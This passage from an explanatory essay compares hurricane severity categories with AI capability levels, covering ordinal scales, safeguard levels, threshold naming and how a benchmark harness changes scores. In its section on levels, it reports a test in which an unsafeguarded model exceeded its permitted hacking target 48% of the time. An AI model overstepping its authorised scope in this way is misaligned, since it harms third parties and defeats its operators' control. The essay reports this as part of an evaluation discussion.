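The original scale also gave each category a range of storm surge, the seawater that a storm pushes ashore. But the height of a surge depends on the shape and depth of the coast as well as on the storm. Hurricane Ike struck Texas in 2008 as a Category 2 storm with a surge of up to 20 feet. The same storm would have produced a surge of only 8 feet at Palm Beach, according to the National Hurricane Center's *Storm Surge Scales and Storm Surge Forecasting*. In 2004, Hurricane Charley, a Category 4 storm, produced a surge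 of about 7 feet in Florida. The center therefore removed surge from the definition in 2010.

This made the category a cleaner measurement of wind, but wind directly causes few of the deaths. *The growing inadequacy of an open-ended Saffir–Simpson hurricane wind scale* (Wehner and Kossin, 2024) cites a study of American deaths from tropical cyclones that attributes 49% to storm surge, 27% to flooding from rain and 8% directly to wind.

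Hurricane Florence was a Category 4 storm over the Atlantic in September 2018 and had weakened to Category 1 when it reached North Carolina. It had also slowed to about 6 miles per hour, so rain kept falling on the same places. Stewart and Berg (2019), in *Hurricane Florence*, report a maximum of 35.93 inches of rain, about 50% above the state's previous record for a tropical cyclone, and count 22 direct and 30 indirect deaths. Insurance Journal's *Hurricane Florence 9th Most Destructive Storm, Caused $24B in Damage* (2019) attributes 15 deaths in the two Carolinas to flooding.

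Hurricane Helene came ashore in Florida in September 2024 at Category 4, which was a fair warning for that coast. By the time floods and landslides were devastating the southern Appalachians, it had weakened to a tropical storm, its winds too weak for any category. *Hurricane Helene* (Hagen, Cangialosi and colleagues, 2025) counts at least 250 deaths in total. Of the direct deaths, EarthSky attributes 94 to freshwater flooding and the landslides it caused, including 77 in the North Carolina mountains, and 65 to wind.

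### More dangers or more categories

Bloemendaal, de Moel and colleagues, in *Adequately Reflecting the Severity of Tropical Cyclones*, propose a scale that covers wind, surge and rain. Forecasters would give each danger its own category from 1 to 5, and the storm's overall category would be at least the highest of the three. If two dangers share a category of 3 or more, the overall category can rise by one, up to a maximum of 6. A storm like Florence, with wind in Category 1, surge in Category 4 and rain in Category 5, would be a Category 5 storm.

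*An experimental test of risk perceptions under a new hurricane classification system* (Mol, Bloemendaal and colleagues, 2025) tested this scale on 4,000 residents of coastal states. Each participant read warnings about ten invented hurricanes. Everyone saw the same forecasts of wind speed, surge height and rainfall. One group also saw each storm's category on the current wind scale, while the other saw a category for each danger and an overall category.

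| Average response | Wind scale | Three-danger scale |
|---|---|---|
| Storms for which people identified the main danger, out of 10 | 1.3 | 3.7 |
| Intention to evacuate, from 1 to 5, for four storms at least two categories higher on the new scale | 4.1 | 4.3 |
| Intention to evacuate for two storms in the same category on both scales | 3.1 | 2.7 |

The researchers had not expected the last result. They suggest that an 8-foot surge sounds alarming by itself but less so with "Category 2" beside it, though they did not test that explanation. They also measured only what people intended to do about hypothetical storms, and the design does not separate the effect of the overall category from that of the three ratings beneath it.

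The National Hurricane Center (2012) opposes combined scales because people cannot tell from a single number which danger they face, or therefore what to do. For example, someone threatened by surge may need to leave, while someone threatened by wind may need to protect their windows. The center prefers a separate warning for each danger. The three-danger scale partly meets this objection, as long as the public sees the separate ratings as well as the overall one.

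Wehner and Kossin's paper examines a hypothetical Category 6 for winds above 192 miles per hour. Five storms between 1980 and 2021 were that strong, all in the last nine years of that period. Kossin says in Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *In a warming world, climate scientists consider category 6 hurricanes* (2024) that the paper is meant to raise awareness and does not propose changing the scale. Other experts told the Associated Press (2024) that they saw no need for a sixth category, since Category 5 already means catastrophic damage. A new top level is useful mainly if somebody would act differently because of it, and this one would not have helped people in the path of Florence.

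### What an ordinal scale permits

Hurricane categories are ordinal, so their numbers show only order. A Category 4 storm's winds are stronger than a Category 2 storm's, but not twice as strong, and the step from 1 to 2 need not equal the step from 4 to 5. Wind pressure on a wall grows with the square of wind speed, so going from the bottom of Category 4 to the bottom of Category 5 adds about twice as much pressure as going from the bottom of Category 1 to the bottom of Category 2. Mol and colleagues cite research showing that most people wrongly expect damage to rise in equal steps.

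Averages of ordinal levels are also meaningless. Suppose one company has models at levels 1 and 3 and another has two models at level 2. Both average 2. If a regulator renamed level 3 "level 10", the order would stay the same, but the first company's average would rise to 5.5. Companies can still be compared by their highest level and by the number of models at each level.

Averaging levels can give the wrong answer, even when each level covers a known range. For example, two protective systems with failure probabilities of 0.05 and 0.0005 are at safety integrity levels 1 and 3. Their levels average to 2, but their average failure probability is about 0.025, which is in level 1. METR's time horizons have a related problem, since equal ratios of task time are not equal steps in ability.

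Adding the ratings fails for the same reason. WBRZ's *Category 6 possible in proposed new hurricane scale that considers all hazards* reported that forecasters would add the three ratings to get a storm's category. The storm like Florence would then score 10 on a scale that stops at 6. A mild storm with ratings of 2, 1 and 1 would become a Category 4, although the actual rule makes it a Category 2.

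Taking the highest rating avoids arithmetic on the ratings but still assumes that Category 4 rain is about as serious as Category 4 wind. Similarly, a regulator who gives an AI model the highest level it reaches for hacking, biological weapons or AI research assumes that a given level is about as serious in one area as in another.

### Below the line

After Hurricane Sally, which dropped about 30 inches of rain as a Category 2 storm, several residents told researchers that they usually leave only for Category 3 and above. Many said the category had misled them. They had taken a low rating for wind as a sign that the storm as a whole was not very dangerous.

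OpenAI made a similar mistake before the Hugging Face attack of July 2026, when it underestimated a model and left it unmonitored. The company later built a test that gives a model a very hard or impossible hacking task and checks whether it goes beyond the target it has permission to attack. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and that Astra never did.

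Sol, the model that overstepped in this test, is below OpenAI's Critical level for hacking, while Astra is at that level. The level is based on how well a model can hack, whereas the test measures whether it stays within its permission. The test is OpenAI's own and covers one kind of situation, so Astra might behave differently in another. "Below Critical for hacking" means only that OpenAI concluded, from the tests it ran, that a model lacked certain abilities. Judging other dangers or how the model behaves requires separate evidence.

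### Danger and protection under one name

Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, are named after biosafety levels. In Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, an ASL described both a model's danger and the safeguards for it. Anthropic rewrote the policy in October 2024 so that an ASL meant a set of safeguards, and separate capability thresholds determined when a model needed them.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution, without settling how dangerous the model was. Axios misread this as a rating of the model, reporting that Anthropic had classified it as level 3 on a four-point scale, meaning that it posed a significantly higher risk.

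The label "ASL-3" identifies the safeguards Anthropic committed to, but people can also make the opposite mistake and treat it as a certificate of safety. Whether the safeguards are sufficient depends on the model and on how well they work. A reader can tell the two kinds of scale apart by asking whether better safeguards could change the level.

### One word in two schemes

Google DeepMind calls the thresholds in its framework "critical capability levels", while OpenAI uses "Critical" only for the higher of its two levels. Google DeepMind's biology threshold is closer to OpenAI's lower level, High. A model that reaches the "critical" level for biology in Google DeepMind's framework could therefore be at roughly High in OpenAI's.

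A level's name can also change meaning within one company. OpenAI could release a model under its 2023 framework only if the model's risk was Medium or lower after safeguards. Since April 2025, High has described a model's ability, and OpenAI can release a High model if it judges the safeguards sufficient. Anyone who applied the 2023 rule to GPT-5, which OpenAI treated as High for biology, would wrongly conclude that the company broke its own policy.

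A missing label can also mislead. Claude Mythos Preview had no hacking level, yet it did better in the UK government's simulated attack than GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had classified as High. Comparing two companies' models requires results from the same test, or at least the full wording of both thresholds.

### A score without its harness

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. A model has to work out the rules and the goal, and it scores higher the fewer moves it needs relative to people. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two sets of results from unpublished games.

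The Standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface, and a model keeps only the notes it selects to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations instead of cutting off the oldest part.

| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
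|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The choice of harness mattered more than the reasoning effort. Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort in the adapter than with maximum effort in the Standard harness. The best adapter run was also cheaper, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000. If a regulator had set a cut-point at 80%, Astra would have been below it at every effort level in the Standard harness and above it at every effort level in the adapter.

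OpenAI's launch table listed Astra's 99.9% beside 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and mentioned the harness only in a footnote. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%. That is 8 times Sol's score, a very large improvement but well short of the 13 times that the table's comparison implies. TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own launch coverage had repeated the comparison without the caveat about the harness.

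OpenAI had a reasonable argument for its choice of harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness then discarded a model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Keeping the reasoning and condensing the history raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. The company's own products use both settings, so a test without them can understate what customers get. But the launch table should have used the same settings for Sol or shown Astra's lower score.

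The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, but a safety regulator who wants to rule out a dangerous ability should use the higher score, because any developer can turn on the adapter's features. TNW also reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% without a harness built by Nvidia and cleared every level with it. ARC Prize now reports results from both harnesses and labels each one. It says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI, since the games have fixed rules and goals and are much simpler than the real world.

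### Why simple labels survive

The hurricane experiment is evidence against publishing only the measurements to keep levels from being misread. Both groups had the same figures for wind, surge and rain, but the group given a category for each danger identified the main danger almost three times as often. Mol and colleagues also gave everyone a link to more detailed forecasts. People who clicked it did slightly worse at identifying the main danger, probably because those who were already unsure were more likely to click.

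Institutions also need labels because they have to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to order an evacuation or apply a safeguard to a model. An interval of 5 to 61 hours for the model's time horizon doesn't settle the safeguard decision unless someone has set a rule for acting on it.

The more people rely on a label, the more harm it does when it omits the main danger. Better labels also had limited effects in the experiment. Even with three ratings, participants identified the main danger in fewer than four storms out of ten, partly because the researchers accepted only one answer when a storm had several serious dangers. The best compromise for AI is probably a separate level for each danger, with the most important details beside it instead of in a footnote.

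### What to publish with a level

A published level should come with the measured value, its interval, the test conditions, the dangers it does not cover and the date. The example below uses METR's result for Claude Opus 4.6 and the illustrative cut-points of 1, 8 and 40 hours given earlier.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Level and what it grades | Level 2 (8 to 40 hours), for ability at software tasks without regard to safeguards |
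| Measured value | 12.0 hours at a 50% success rate |
| Interval | 5.3 to 60.6 hours at 95% confidence, which covers levels 1 to 3 |
| Test conditions | METR's suite of 228 tasks, six to eight attempts at each, cheating counted as failure |
| Dangers not covered | Biological weapons, persuasion, and whether the model stays within its instructions |
| Date | METR's data as of 6 October 2026, including the correction of March 2026 |

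The required success rate has to appear beside the level, because the same model is only at level 1 when that rate is 80%. For a test like ARC-AGI-3, the conditions should include the harness, the reasoning effort, the cost and whether the questions were public. Readers also need the number of questions to judge how much of a score could be chance. TNW cites two Stanford researchers who found that Astra's system card did not give this number for OpenAI's internal test of false statements.

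The date is necessary because published scores change. According to TNW, Fortune compared saved copies of OpenAI's launch post for Astra and found that five figures had changed after publication. Astra's rate of false statements went from 4.2% to 2% and back. Sol's score on a test of recent software flaws rose from 5.5% to 11.5%, a result that used a reasoning setting OpenAI does not sell. Vincent Sunn Chen of the AI company Snorkel AI told Fortune that scores routinely shift in the last hours before a launch, as companies finalize the model, the harness and the marking. He suggests that companies state what changed whenever they revise a published figure.
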